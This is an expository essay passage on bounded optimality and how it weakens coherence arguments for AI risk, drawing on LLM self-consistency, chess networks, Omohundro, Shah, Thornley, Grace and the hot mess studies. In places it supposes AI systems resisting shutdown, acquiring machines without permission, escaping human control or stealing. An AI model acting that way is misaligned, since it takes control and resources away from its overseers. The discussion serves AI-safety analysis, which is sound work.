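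Whether a conflict between beliefs is excusable depends largely on how hard it is to find. Cherniak's calculation about 140 beliefs shows that no machine can rule out every possible contradiction, so a conflict that only a long chain of reasoning would reveal may be excusable. Contradictory statements in the same short answer usually aren't excusable, because comparing them takes little work.

### Rules of thumb, framing, randomness and incomplete preferences

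Simple rules for choosing can produce circular preferences. The psychologist Amos Tversky, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, suggested in 1969 that such a method could still be better than a consistent one, given the difficulty of evaluating options. Suppose someone is choosing among three apartments:

- A has 40 square meters and costs $1,000 a month.
- B has 50 square meters and costs $1,040.
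- C has 60 square meters and costs $1,080.

The rule is to take the larger apartment if the rents differ by less than $50, and otherwise the cheaper one. It favors B over A, C over B, and A over C, which is a cycle. A person walking between apartments may find this rule good enough. A computer could instead put a price on each square meter and subtract the value of the space from the rent. This takes one multiplication and one subtraction per apartment and can never produce a cycle, so the standard does not excuse a computer's use of the cruder rule.

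Some apparent cycles are not lapses. The same encyclopedia article describes research on foraging animals. An animal's current options may indicate what will be available soon, so it can choose in a seemingly circular way and still get as much food as possible.

A *framing effect* is a change in choice caused by a different description of the same options. For example, a patient might accept an operation when told it has a 90 percent survival rate but refuse it when told it has a 10 percent death rate. Avoiding every framing effect would require recognizing all equivalent descriptions, which can be as hard as calculating a remote digit of π. Recognizing that these two descriptions are equivalent takes one subtraction. The standard can excuse a limited machine for missing an obscure equivalence, but rarely for missing one this simple.

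*Randomness* does not help an ideal reasoner that has perfect memory and no opponent. It can help when memory is limited, as Wilson showed, or when there is an opponent. Halpern and Pass discuss tennis players, who tend to switch the direction of their serves too often for the sequence to be truly random. If randomizing better would take some of the server's concentration, and exploiting the pattern would take even more of the receiver's, both may be playing sensibly. The server's pattern might no longer be excusable if the receiver had a computer to exploit it. Neither limited memory nor an opponent justifies randomness when a language model answers an ordinary factual question with a single token, and taking the most probable token requires no more computation than drawing one at random.

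*Incomplete preferences* leave some pairs of options unranked, without treating them as equally good. The Stanford article describes completeness as more of a mathematical convenience than a requirement of rationality, so a gap may not be a lapse. But a program that can't rank a job in Paris against a job in Rome might exchange Paris for Rome, and then Rome for the Paris job with a $100 pay cut. A record of past trades would prevent this with little extra computation, so the standard may excuse the gap, but it doesn't excuse the $100 loss.

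### A language model that disagrees with itself

Language models often give different answers to the same question when sampled repeatedly. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, treat failures to give the best answer as irrationality, separate from having the wrong values. They define a model's shortfall as the difference between its score and the score it would get with the best possible weights. That benchmark is bounded optimality with a fixed network design.

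Qian and He measure models against a different standard. For mathematics and programming, they use a perfect score. For conversation, they use the answers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, as a stand-in for rational ones. Another model compared each answer with a preferred reference answer, giving 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. On one set of conversations, DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 0.713 and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.492. Qian and He report the difference of 0.221 as Llama's shortfall, but a network with 8 billion parameters may have no weights that would match one with 1.6 trillion, so the figure doesn't show how much of the shortfall is avoidable.

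Qian and He found that *self-consistency* improved results without changing the model's weights. This method samples several responses from the same model and combines them into one answer, usually by taking the most common. If a question has two possible answers and each independent sample is right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote of five is right 68 percent of the time but uses about five times as many tokens as one sample. The single-sample errors that voting would correct are therefore a fault only if the compute budget allows for the extra samples and the improvement is worth the extra computation.

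Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. If each sample is right only 40 percent of the time, taking the majority of five makes the system more consistent but lowers its accuracy to 32 percent.

### Cooperation between simple machines

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds, ideal players always defect. No one can retaliate after the last round, so both players will defect in it. Cooperating in the round before therefore brings no reward, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round.

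Russell and Subramanian noted Neyman's proof that limits on memory can make cooperation possible. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* surveys this work and gives more exact conditions. His original 1985 result requires both machines' numbers of internal states to lie between a small and a large power of the number of rounds. In 1994, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis showed that it is enough for the smaller machine's number of states to grow more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. If both machines are large enough, with exponentially many states, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as for players without memory limits.

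A memory of b bits has 2^b states, so a machine needs little memory to have an exponential number of them. It can follow any strategy in a 100-round game by recording the opponent's moves, which takes at most 100 bits. Almost any computer has that much memory, so this result can't excuse a computer for cooperating in such a game.

A little noise can also break the cooperation. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the cooperation usually depends on "exhausting" the machine with a pattern of moves so complicated that following it takes all its memory.

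Halpern and Pass offer a simpler explanation, in which players lose points for using memory instead of having a limited amount of it. In their version of the game, a player gets 3 points in a round if both cooperate, and 5 for defecting while the other cooperates. A player using *tit for tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. If the game displays that move, the player doesn't have to remember anything. The only way to do better against tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2 points but requires remembering the round number. If each round counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, a gain of 2 points in round 50 is worth about 0.01 points at the start. If remembering the round number loses a player more than that, tit for tat is the best reply to itself. Halpern and Pass suggest testing this explanation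 by showing players how many rounds remain, since players who don't have to remember the count would have no reason to cooperate at the end.

An excuse based on the effort of doing better is only as good as the evidence for that effort. Halpern and Pass admit that their framework can justify any strategy if switching to another takes enough effort. They reply that people do keep using inferior strategies to avoid the effort of changing. That may explain people's behavior, but bounded optimality doesn't excuse it, because the standard doesn't count the effort of finding or installing a better program.

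### Do limits change what is rational?

Philosophers disagree about whether an excusable lapse is still irrational. Cherniak thought cognitive limits lower the standard of rationality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his theory of minimal rationality requires an agent with inconsistent beliefs to eliminate some of the inconsistencies some of the time. He argued that people often have better things to do than keep their beliefs perfectly consistent.

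The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah worried that conditions like Cherniak's are too weak. In the encyclopedia's example, an agent that removed a few inconsistencies only on Tuesdays would meet Cherniak's condition. Cherniak's fuller theory requires more of an agent when its memory makes the relevant information easily available. Bounded optimality also rules out the Tuesday agent, provided that its checks are worth the computation they take and would be equally valuable on other days.

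The philosopher Julia Staffel keeps perfect coherence as the ideal, although she says people can't achieve it (*Philosopher explores what it means to be imperfectly rational*, University of Colorado Boulder, 2021). In her book *Unsettled Thoughts*, she argues that approaching the ideal is still worthwhile because less incoherent degrees of belief are generally more accurate and guide action better. *Settling the Unsettled* explains her distinction between goods that bring more benefit the closer one gets to them and winner-take-all goods, such as a dream job, where the second-best candidate gets nothing.

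Partial coherence can help. Suppose someone gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6. They would pay $0.60 for each of two bets, one paying $1 if it rains and the other $1 if it doesn't, and so lose $0.20 whatever happens. Lowering both probabilities to 0.55 halves the loss and reduces the total squared error from 0.52 to 0.505, whether or not it rains. But some ways of becoming fully coherent can reduce accuracy. If the person keeps 0.6 for rain and lowers the other probability to 0.4, the error rises to 0.72 on a dry day.

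The philosopher David Thorstad argues that limited thinkers often have to give up accuracy to gain coherence. In the British Society for the Philosophy of Science's *Accuracy and Coherence*, he compares this with the better-known trade-off between accuracy and effort. Suppose a machine has room for two small networks, one for drug questions and one for diet questions. Each is right 90 percent of the time in its own field, but they sometimes contradict each other. A single network of the same total size never contradicts itself but is right only 85 percent of the time. The inconsistent pair is better if the goal is correct answers.

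Staffel and Thorstad can both be right. More coherent beliefs may be better, other things being equal, but a limited machine may have to use a worse method to reach them. Bounded optimality compares the finished programs, so it takes both effects into account.

Other philosophers hold that limits excuse the agent but do not change what is rational. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the position of Richard Feldman and Earl Conee, who point out that some standards are beyond normal human ability. On their view, if a mother's evidence supports her son's guilt, believing that he is guilty is the justified attitude, even though she may be psychologically unable to believe it. They also mention teachers whose standard for an A is out of reach for most students. The encyclopedia includes the reply that a standard nobody could meet, such as requiring a proof that 0 = 1, would be unreasonable.

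This disagreement is more about the word "rational" than about how to assess a machine. Both sides can accept that the program falls short of ideal choice and that no better program would fit on the machine. The ideal standard is still useful to someone deciding whether to buy a larger machine, because it shows how much there is to gain. Excusing a lapse also doesn't reduce the damage it does. A user who loses 50 to an exploiter has still lost 50, even if checking every decision would have cost more.

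### Repeated positions and unfinished wins

One defect in Ruoss and colleagues' chess networks is harder to judge. A chess game can end in a draw when the same position occurs three times, but the networks' input describes only the current position. A network that is winning easily may therefore choose a move that lets the opponent claim a draw.

No change to the weights could fix this, because the network's input is the same whether a position is new or has already occurred twice. If only the weights can vary, the standard excuses the defect completely. But Ruoss and colleagues found a simple repair outside the network: before choosing a move, the system checks whether any candidate move would cause a third repetition, and if so, sets that move's estimated chance of winning to 50 percent, the value of a draw.

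A typical game has about 80 positions, which take up only a few kilobytes, and comparing them takes far less computation than running a network with 270 million weights. If the machine is the whole chip, bounded optimality therefore doesn't excuse the unrepaired program's mistake. Even with the repair, the system can't plan several moves ahead to avoid being forced into a repetition. The standard may excuse this lapse, because preventing it would require a search or a network that takes the game's history as input, and either might use resources that are more valuable elsewhere.

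The networks' trouble with finishing won games comes instead from their training labels. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports how many moves the mate will take, but Ruoss and colleagues labeled all such moves as having a 100 percent chance of winning. These labels don't train a network to prefer a faster mate. In one game, their 9-million-weight network could have forced mate in three moves but chose a line that took five. Each extra move is another chance to make a mistake. If each one carries a 1 percent risk of throwing away the win, 50 extra moves carry a risk of about 39 percent.

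The repair for this defect uses Stockfish to choose among the winning moves. A machine that can run the repair can also run Stockfish for the whole game, and Stockfish plays much better than the network. The repair is therefore better evidence that the network is a poor use of such a machine than that the network could avoid the defect on its own.

The training labels could instead give slightly higher values to faster mates, which would require no extra computation during play. Stockfish already provides the necessary information. Learning the distinction might use some of the network's capacity, but probably not enough to outweigh the benefit. The defect is therefore probably a fault if the goal is to win games, but it isn't a lapse if the goal is only to predict the current labels, because they give a mate in five the same value as a mate in three.

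## What the standard does to coherence arguments for AI risk

The coherence argument for AI risk starts from the idea that capable agents don't waste what they value. In its usual form it has four steps:

1. Very capable agents avoid dominated strategies.
2. An agent whose choices can't be represented as maximizing expected utility pursues dominated strategies.
3. So very capable agents will look like expected-utility maximizers.
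4. Expected-utility maximizers with the wrong goals are dangerous.

Bounded optimality mainly weakens the claim that capable agents avoid dominated strategies. A limited machine can't avoid all of them, and avoiding some would use resources that are more valuable elsewhere. Several other objections to coherence arguments apply even to a machine with unlimited computing power, and if they succeed, there is less of the argument left for bounded optimality to weaken.

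### The original versions

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the coherence argument in a 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). Rivals profit from an agent's irrational habits, so markets and natural selection tend to remove the habits that someone is currently exploiting. Omohundro expected an AI that can rewrite its own program to also repair weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet and, in the limit, to maximize expected utility. He illustrated the danger with a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It would try to stop people from switching it off, because it can't win games while it is off, and it would break into other machines and steal resources.

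Designers also have a motive to build consistent systems. *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of Israel's Iron Dome missile defense, which uses two $50,000 interceptors for each rocket it targets. If interceptions always worked, the system should fire whenever the expected harm exceeds $100,000. Suppose it fires at a rocket with an expected harm of $60,000 and ignores one with an expected harm of $400,000. Firing at the more dangerous rocket instead would prevent another $340,000 of harm with the same two interceptors, so the designers would want to remove the inconsistency.

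Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, developed the argument further in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which supports the link between incoherence and waste with a version of the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires U($1 million) > 0.9 × U($5 million) and the second requires the reverse inequality, so no utility function fits both.

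Someone with these preferences can lose two cents. They start with a 50 percent chance of $1 million and pay a penny to exchange it for a 45 percent chance of $5 million. A coin toss then decides whether the game continues. If it does, they hold a 90 percent chance of $5 million, and they pay another penny to switch back to what is now a certain $1 million. If the game ends, they have wasted one penny. In either case, they would have done better to refuse both trades. A person who foresees the second payment can avoid the loss by refusing the first trade, so this simple version works only against someone who doesn't look ahead.

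### Objections that apply even with unlimited computation

The conclusion that capable agents will look like expected-utility maximizers may be true but uninformative. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, points out that every policy maximizes some utility function. For any history h and action a, let

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent's policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

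If a utility function assigns the highest possible utility to whatever the agent does at each step, the agent maximizes it no matter how it behaves. A robot that only twitches perfectly maximizes such a function, and nobody can exploit the robot.

A slightly wrong utility function need not be dangerous. Shah imagines a function that assigns 1 to some complete histories of the world and 0 to the rest, and mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe. The usual fears concern the much narrower class of functions that lead an agent to pursue a goal across many situations. Shah agrees that nobody would build an intelligent robot that only twitches, but the coherence argument was supposed to work without facts about what people build.

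The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to the link between incoherence and dominated strategies. He examined the theorems that writers on AI risk usually cite and found none that derives expected-utility maximization from avoiding dominated strategies alone. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns agents whose preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, and does not involve dominated strategies. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem does involve them, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Dutch book arguments, which show that people with inconsistent degrees of belief will accept bets that together guarantee a loss, constrain beliefs but not preferences.

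Thornley's main target is completeness. He proposes that an agent that can't rank the Paris and Rome jobs can avoid trading its way to lower pay by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. This rule doesn't require the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it reasons backward from the last one.

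Suppose the agent can take A now or move on to a choice between B and C. It moves on only if at least one of B and C is not worse than A. If B is worse than A, the rule requires the agent to choose C. That would go against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, and the agent would have taken A at the start. An agent can therefore have incomplete preferences, and so fail to maximize expected utility over the jobs it might end up with, without pursuing a dominated strategy of this kind.

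Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model an AI's behavior. His main objection concerns continuity, for which nobody has found a true money pump. Suppose an agent prefers $10 to $5, but would rather have a certain $5 than accept any risk of death, however small, for a chance at $10. It will then pay a penny out of the $10 to remove a risk of death, whether that risk is 10 percent or one in a billion. Each penny buys a lower risk of death, so the agent doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss, though its payments may seem excessive. Bales doubts that advanced AI would necessarily avoid such behavior.

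Shah's objection, that every agent maximizes some utility function, is compatible with Thornley's, which describes agents that don't, because the two differ in what the utility function can depend on. If it can depend on the whole history, including the agent's own actions, every agent maximizes one and the conclusion of the coherence arguments predicts nothing. If it can depend only on final outcomes, such as which job the agent ends up with, the conclusion predicts much more but doesn't follow from the premises.

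Grace replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that the argument can matter without being a proof, because it may still make some kinds of behavior more likely. She describes an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less access than the original $5 bought. If the assistant cares about good memberships and the user's money but weighs them differently from one choice to the next, it is failing by its own criteria, even though an observer could claim that it wanted exactly this sequence.

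The assistant and its makers then both have a reason to fix the flaw, and competitors without it will tend to do better. Grace expects a reformed agent to resemble the original with less internal conflict, not something like the twitching robot, and to pursue goals more effectively. For example, an agent that works toward a result 60 percent of the time and against it 40 percent makes only a fifth of the progress of one that always works toward it.

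This is a good reply to Shah if he meant that coherence tells us nothing about what to expect, but it doesn't establish how strong the force is. Grace notes that people still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. The force may also be absent in some systems. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, it applies only to creatures whose choices might thwart their own preferences.

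### When avoiding a loss takes computation

The strength of Grace's force depends partly on how hard it is to remove an inconsistency. By Omohundro's formula, finding the ideal action by straightforward calculation takes a number of operations proportional to N × S^N × A^N, where S is the number of possible sensations, A the number of possible actions and N the number of time steps. For 10 sensations, 10 actions and 10 steps, this is about 10²¹. With 20 steps instead of 10, it is about 2 × 10⁴¹.

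On a real machine, a loss is avoidable only if some feasible program avoids it. Even then, a capable agent has no reason to switch to that program if the program would do worse overall. So the claim that capable agents avoid dominated strategies should be weakened to the claim that they remove incoherence when doing so is feasible and improves overall performance.

A defender could keep the original wording by counting only feasible programs as available alternatives. Capable agents would then avoid all dominated strategies, almost by definition. But an incoherent agent would no longer necessarily pursue a dominated strategy, because there may be no feasible program that does better. The argument is valid only if both premises use the same set of alternatives, and on a limited machine one premise or the other fails.

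The table shows how each step changes.

| Step | Ideal reasoner | Limited machine |
|---|---|---|
| Capable agents avoid dominated strategies | All of them | Those that a feasible program could avoid without doing worse overall |
| Incoherent agents pursue dominated strategies | True only with further assumptions, such as completeness | The same, if infeasible alternatives count |
| Capable agents look like expected-utility maximizers | In every choice | Mainly where inconsistency is costly and repair is cheap |
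| Such agents with wrong goals are dangerous | If their goals lead to harmful actions | If they pursue those goals competently enough to do harm |

Omohundro and Yudkowsky anticipated this objection. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro said that an AI would want to eliminate its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". He later defined "rationally shaped" systems as those that approximate fully rational action as well as their computing resources allow, which is close to bounded optimality. In his slides for *Minds making minds* (2011), he conjectured that self-improving minds come to approximate the best mind for their resources. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, which gives Yudkowsky's version, likewise predicts that incoherence will be removed only when this takes a reasonable amount of computation. The objection therefore defeats the simple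 argument more clearly than it defeats theirs.

Approximate coherence may also be enough to predict most of an agent's choices, for example if 99 percent of them fit one utility function. But the remaining inconsistencies are unlikely to be spread evenly. A program does best by using its memory and time on situations that are common or have high stakes in its environments, so more inconsistencies should remain in situations that are rare or absent there. If the environments consist of ordinary office work, a chance to escape human control may be one of those situations. The revised argument then gives little reason to expect the agent either to pursue a goal consistently or to behave harmlessly when it gets that chance.

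### How much incoherence would remain?

As computation gets cheaper, more inconsistencies become worth repairing. In the earlier example of circular preferences, a full consistency check cost twice as much as it saved, so it would break even if its cost fell by half. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of AI performance has recently fallen by far more than half.

However, some inconsistencies take so much computation to fix that faster machines barely help. Each belief added to Cherniak's 140 doubles the number of combinations to check, so a machine a thousand times faster than his supercomputer could check only about 150 beliefs in the same time. A more capable agent is also likely to have more beliefs and work on harder problems. Faster computation should therefore remove many simple inconsistencies, but it gives no reason to expect all inconsistencies to disappear.

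Yudkowsky's main reply is that people may be unable to see the flaws that remain. Shah includes this point when he states the coherence argument, saying that a powerful agent might leave a flaw in place because fixing it isn't worth the effort, but that we would not notice an exploitable one. Arbital gives the example of an AI that estimates the probability of a mathematical claim, A, as 0.3. Someone then asks for the probability that both A and another claim, B, are true. B is a useful step in proving A, so considering it makes A seem more likely, and the AI answers 0.6. Two claims together can't be more probable than one of them alone, so the answers conflict. But an observer would have to understand the proof to predict this conflict, and the AI should be able to remove any conflict simple enough for people to predict.

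This is a sensible default for an agent much more capable than we are, if we know nothing specific about its flaws. It is weaker when people can experiment. Sandmann and colleagues examined the internal values of Leela's network to find the puzzles it had solved and then "forgot", and they didn't need to play better chess than Leela to do this. Evaluators can also ask many copies of a model the same question in different words and compare the answers.

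The default also assumes that something has already removed the flaws that are easy to fix. Training doesn't always do this. In Wang and colleagues' contests, it left a flaw that people could see and fix with a simple rule, although that flaw was poor budgeting, not incoherent preferences. Arbital also describes exceptions to the default. Harmless inconsistencies might remain because removing them would bring no benefit, and developers might create a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on enormous amounts of hardware, without the kind of optimization that removes incoherence.

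Adversaries may find the remaining flaws even if ordinary users never do. Bounded optimality takes this into account, since adversaries are part of the environment. They are especially important when an AI system runs in many identical copies. Suppose it costs an attacker $10,000 to find a trick that wins $1 from each copy. The search would lose money against one copy but bring in $1 million against a million copies.

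Adversaries also have limited computing power, so flaws that take enough computation to find may survive. An agent can also protect itself without becoming fully coherent, for example by refusing to trade with strangers, limiting how much it can lose in a day, or following Thornley's rule about options it has turned down. Adversaries therefore create pressure for programs that don't lose much to them, which is a weaker requirement than having a single utility function.

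The strongest reply is that an agent can be dangerous without being coherent. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network played at grandmaster level against people despite its trouble handling repeated positions and finishing games it was winning. A perfect player would beat it, but that doesn't make it any easier for a person to beat. Similarly, an AI system can steal money if it is better at stealing than its targets are at preventing it.

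This reply preserves the concern about risk but makes it depend less on the coherence argument. The danger then depends on whether the system has harmful goals and can pursue them well enough to succeed against people. Evidence about its training and abilities can address both questions directly. Coherence still affects the size of the danger, since an agent that often undoes its own work will accomplish less.

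### Coherence for limited reasoners

Arbital suggests that advanced agents might strictly obey some bounded version of the usual rules for beliefs. Such a version would need an account of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what the agent already knows, such as the value of Savage's remote digit of π. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues offered an account of logical uncertainty in *Logical Induction* (2016).

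"Logical Induction" describes a reasoner that sets a price between 0 and 1 for each mathematical claim and updates its prices every day. Traders can buy and sell contracts at these prices, and each contract pays $1 if its claim is true. A separate process proves more claims over time. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to choose its trades grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of days so far. The reasoner meets the paper's standard if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

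Suppose that each day a reasoner sets a price for a contract that pays $1 if a new remote digit of π is a 7, and that no efficient method can predict these digits better than chance. If the reasoner keeps setting the price at $0.20, a trader can sell it a contract every day. About one in ten will pay out, so the trader makes an average of $0.10 per contract, or about $100 over 1,000 days. The trader's total profit would grow without limit, so a reasoner that meets the standard must eventually set its prices close to $0.10.

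An ideal reasoner would calculate each digit and set every price at 0 or 1. The limited reasoner can't, but it can recognize that a 7 should turn up about one time in ten. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm meets their standard and that its prices approach consistent probabilities in the limit. So avoiding exploitation still leads to a kind of coherence when computing power is limited, as long as the traders are limited too.

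This result is important for the coherence argument, but it doesn't restore the original conclusion. The standard allows any finite loss and sets no general deadline for improvement, so a reasoner could set foolish prices for a million days and still meet it. The unspecified constant in asymptotic bounded optimality creates a similar problem. The algorithm in the proof is also far too slow for practical use, so it is not a bounded-optimal program for any ordinary machine. Finally, the standard concerns beliefs about what is true, so a reasoner could meet it without wanting anything.

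### Would the best program have goals?

Bounded optimality does not by itself imply that a program has goals, because the utility function in its definition is the designer's. The best program for the mail sorter, for example, need not represent the value of a correctly sorted letter. According to Omohundro, the best designs for machines with few resources simply react to each stimulus, and as resources increase, the best designs also include learning, then memory of past events, then deliberation.

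Goals can be useful because they save memory. Suppose a delivery robot works in a building with 1,000 rooms, each with four doors. It could store the right door for every pair of current room and destination, which requires about a million entries. Or it could store a map with about 4,000 entries and use a short program to search for a route. The search takes longer for each delivery but needs much less memory. If memory is scarce and there is enough time, the best program will search, and it must represent its destination to do so.

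This is a goal in a limited sense, because the user supplies the destination and the robot no longer needs it after arriving. It takes a further step to get from such a goal to a lasting preference about the state of the world, and Omohundro's argument for that step concerns systems that redesign themselves. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) argues that such a system needs a precise model of its own utility function and so will be driven to represent that function explicitly. Shah would expect an agent that maximizes an explicit utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because a function has to be fairly simple to be represented explicitly. But many bounded-optimal programs cannot redesign themselves, and the definition of bounded optimality does not require that ability.

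Even when the best program has goals, they may not be the designer's. If every building in the environments has its mail room next to the elevator, the elevator-seeking robot from the earlier example and a robot that seeks mail rooms can both be bounded-optimal. The evaluator can use bounded optimality to tell them apart only if the environments include buildings where the mail room is away from the elevator.

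### Long tasks and extra resources

A program with no lasting goals of its own might still plan and acquire resources, because doing so may help it complete more of its task. For example, an agent that produces 1 unit of work per day for 100 days produces 100 units. If it spends the first 10 days obtaining a second machine and then produces 2 units per day for the remaining 90, it produces 180. If the goal counts only completed work and the agent's hardware can run a program that does this, the program that works for all 100 days on one machine is not bounded-optimal. The second machine counts as part of the environment here, since the agent begins without it.

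Limited computing power can strengthen an AI system's incentive to seek resources. A reasoner that chooses perfectly and instantly has nothing to gain from a faster chip, but a limited one may be able to make better decisions with more computation. According to the slides *Minds making minds*, the same is true of self-improvement, which every limited AI will want and a fully rational one doesn't need. Omohundro also argues that systems too weak to act on their motivations will be driven to increase their resources until they can. So the concern about AI systems seeking resources remains when bounded optimality replaces perfect rationality, and in this respect it grows.

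The incentive depends on the task's length and the consequences of acquiring resources. For a task of less than 20 days, the agent in the example produces more by working with its original machine. If trying to get a second machine carries a 50 percent risk that people will shut the agent down before it produces anything, the expected output from trying falls to 90 units over 100 days, and the best program doesn't try. It also doesn't try if the designer's utility function subtracts more than 80 units for taking a machine without permission. But if the training score counts only completed work, training may favor a program that takes the machine even when the designer cares about permission.

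The available actions matter too. Omohundro expected even a chess robot to break into other computers, and said his argument applied to systems of any design. Stockfish and Leela play far better than any human and have shown no sign of doing this. They can output only chess moves, and people developed them for environments that contain only chess games. A program that used part of its memory to represent banks or other computers would usually play worse chess on the same machine. Bounded optimality therefore explains why a program can be very good at a narrow task without having a drive to acquire resources.

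That explanation doesn't cover agents that work for weeks with access to money, email and cloud computing. For these agents, obtaining another machine may be an ordinary and often permitted action. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, found Omohundro's case for resource-seeking intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical". For a particular agent, the case becomes a practical question of whether programs that acquire resources outperform those that don't, given the agent's hardware, its environment and how its designers score its work.

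## Whether more capable models behave more coherently

The simple coherence argument predicts that each generation of models will contradict itself less than the last, until almost no exploitable inconsistencies remain. If training brings networks close to the best feasible program, bounded optimality predicts that inconsistencies that are harmful and easy to catch should disappear, while others should last because fixing them would hurt performance more than help it. A third view, the hot mess theory, is that systems become less coherent as they become more intelligent.

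A general decline in incoherence would not be evidence for one of the first two views over the other. Both predict it, because more inconsistencies are worth fixing when computation takes fewer resources. It is more useful to look at which inconsistencies remain. Suppose a model buys airline tickets. If it would pay more for a flight of "150 minutes" than for an identical one of "two and a half hours", the mistake is easy to catch. But the prices it would pay for hundreds of combinations of tickets might also contradict each other in a way that only a very long calculation would reveal.

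| Finding in more capable models | View it would support |
|---|---|
| Easy and hard inconsistencies both disappear, even where they do no harm | Steady convergence on coherence |
| Easy ones disappear and hard ones remain | Lasting incoherence where repair costs too much |
| Easy ones remain although they do harm | Neither, since training has left an avoidable fault |
| Both kinds become more common on the same tasks | The hot mess theory |

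### The survey behind the hot mess theory

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory in a 2023 essay and tested it with a small survey. Volunteers listed 60 entities, including machine learning models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five raters ranked them by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, which the instructions described partly as how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behavior. Among living creatures, among organizations and among machine learning models, entities ranked as smarter tended to be ranked as less coherent.

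The survey measured opinions, and Sohl-Dickstein called it a pilot. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. He also pointed out that people may think a clever entity's actions are incoherent because they don't understand its reasons. Organizations can become well known by being very capable or very well coordinated, so the two qualities could be negatively related among the well-known organizations on the list even if they are unrelated in general.

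Even if the theory is right, a less coherent system can be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that effectiveness is roughly a system's capability multiplied by the fraction of it that the system uses coherently. A system with a capability of 10 that uses 90 percent of it coherently would have an effectiveness of 9, while one with a capability of 100 that uses only 50 percent coherently would have an effectiveness of 50.

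### Measuring inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their own average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

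error-incoherence = variance / error

The measure is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its answers are right on average and all the error comes from variation among them. It can rise even as the model improves. Suppose the right answer is 10, and two models each have two possible answers, which they give equally often.

| Model | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
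|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 or 7 | 25 | 4 | 29 | 14% |
| Large | 8 or 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

The large model has lower bias and lower variance than the small one. Its error-incoherence is higher only because its bias has fallen further than its variance.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were frontier models in mid-2025, and open-weight Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and 500 programming tasks in which an agent had to fix a real software problem. Other questions covered AI safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 responses to each question.

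Their most consistent finding was that error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning or the number of actions. This held when they compared questions that needed more reasoning with questions that needed less. It also held when they split the responses to each question by length, although the longer and shorter halves were about equally accurate. Telling models to reason for longer had a much smaller effect, and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

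The effect of scale depended on the experiment. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with model size, though the trend was noisy. In the Llama 3 family, it did not rise with size, even on the hardest MMLU questions.

In a synthetic task, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each network then took 2,048 steps by itself from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks had lower bias and variance, but bias fell much faster with size. The researchers suggest that the networks learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

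Averaging several of o4-mini's responses to a science question also reduced error-incoherence. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of responses, while bias stayed the same. An agent that acts in the world often can't use this method, because it can't undo its first attempt and try again.

### What error-incoherence leaves out

Under the formula for programming tasks, a model's error-incoherence on a unit test equals the probability that its code passes, a result that is not in the paper. If that probability is p, the average error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence is p. A model that passes the test 90 percent of the time therefore has an error-incoherence of 90 percent, compared with 10 percent for a model that passes 10 percent of the time. The same is true of multiple-choice questions under the squared-error version of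 the measure, if the model always picks the same wrong answer when it errs.

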